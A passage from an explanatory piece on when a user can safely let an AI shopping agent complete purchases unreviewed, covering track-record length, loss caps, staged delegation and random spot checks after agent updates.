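The headphones and the ticket cost the same, but the agent needs a record about eleven times as long for the ticket because the buyer can't return it. At one purchase a week, building a long enough record would take seven months for household supplies and more than ten years for tickets. The agent will almost certainly have changed by then, so the user should keep reviewing ticket and holiday purchases however good the record is.

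These figures are cautious because they use the highest error rate consistent with the record. A user who accepts 80 percent confidence can replace the 3 in the formula with 1.6, which cuts the required purchases from 30 to 16. Other evidence, such as good results on similar tasks, can justify relaxing checks a little sooner. But if the user would notice only half of the errors, the required numbers double.

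A shorter record can also be enough if the user limits the possible loss. The user can do that immediately by capping spending at $10 per purchase or choosing a shop with free returns, while adding a hundred successful purchases to the record might take two years.

### Widening delegation in steps

An agent can take on more of a purchase without completing it. In *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a study of automatic purchases, the agent's instructions list five levels: recommending a product, making a shortlist, filling a cart, going to checkout and buying. The agent also receives the product's return policy, which affects how much harm a wrong purchase would do.

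The first four levels let the user correct a mistake before paying, so a user can move through them fairly quickly. The last level doesn't, so it requires a much longer record. Carts that the user reviewed and found correct are good evidence that the agent chooses well, but they aren't evidence that it enters the right card or delivery address. The user should therefore check the first few completed orders too.

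It's best to give an agent more freedom one kind of task at a time. For example, a user might let the agent reorder dishwasher tablets from the same shop for up to $10, but still let it only fill the cart for electronics and shortlist flights. Thirty correct tablet orders would justify skipping the review for tablets but not for flights.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for agents that act with less human involvement. They note that an agent with a 90 percent success rate and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts on its own.

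Once the user stops reviewing every order, occasional checks can keep the record up to date. Suppose the user reviews one order in five, chosen at random, and an update raises the error rate to 10 percent. If each review catches 80 percent of errors, the user would find the first error after about 62 orders on average. Spot checks are therefore too slow to replace a new round of reviews after a known update, though they can eventually reveal a change nobody announced.
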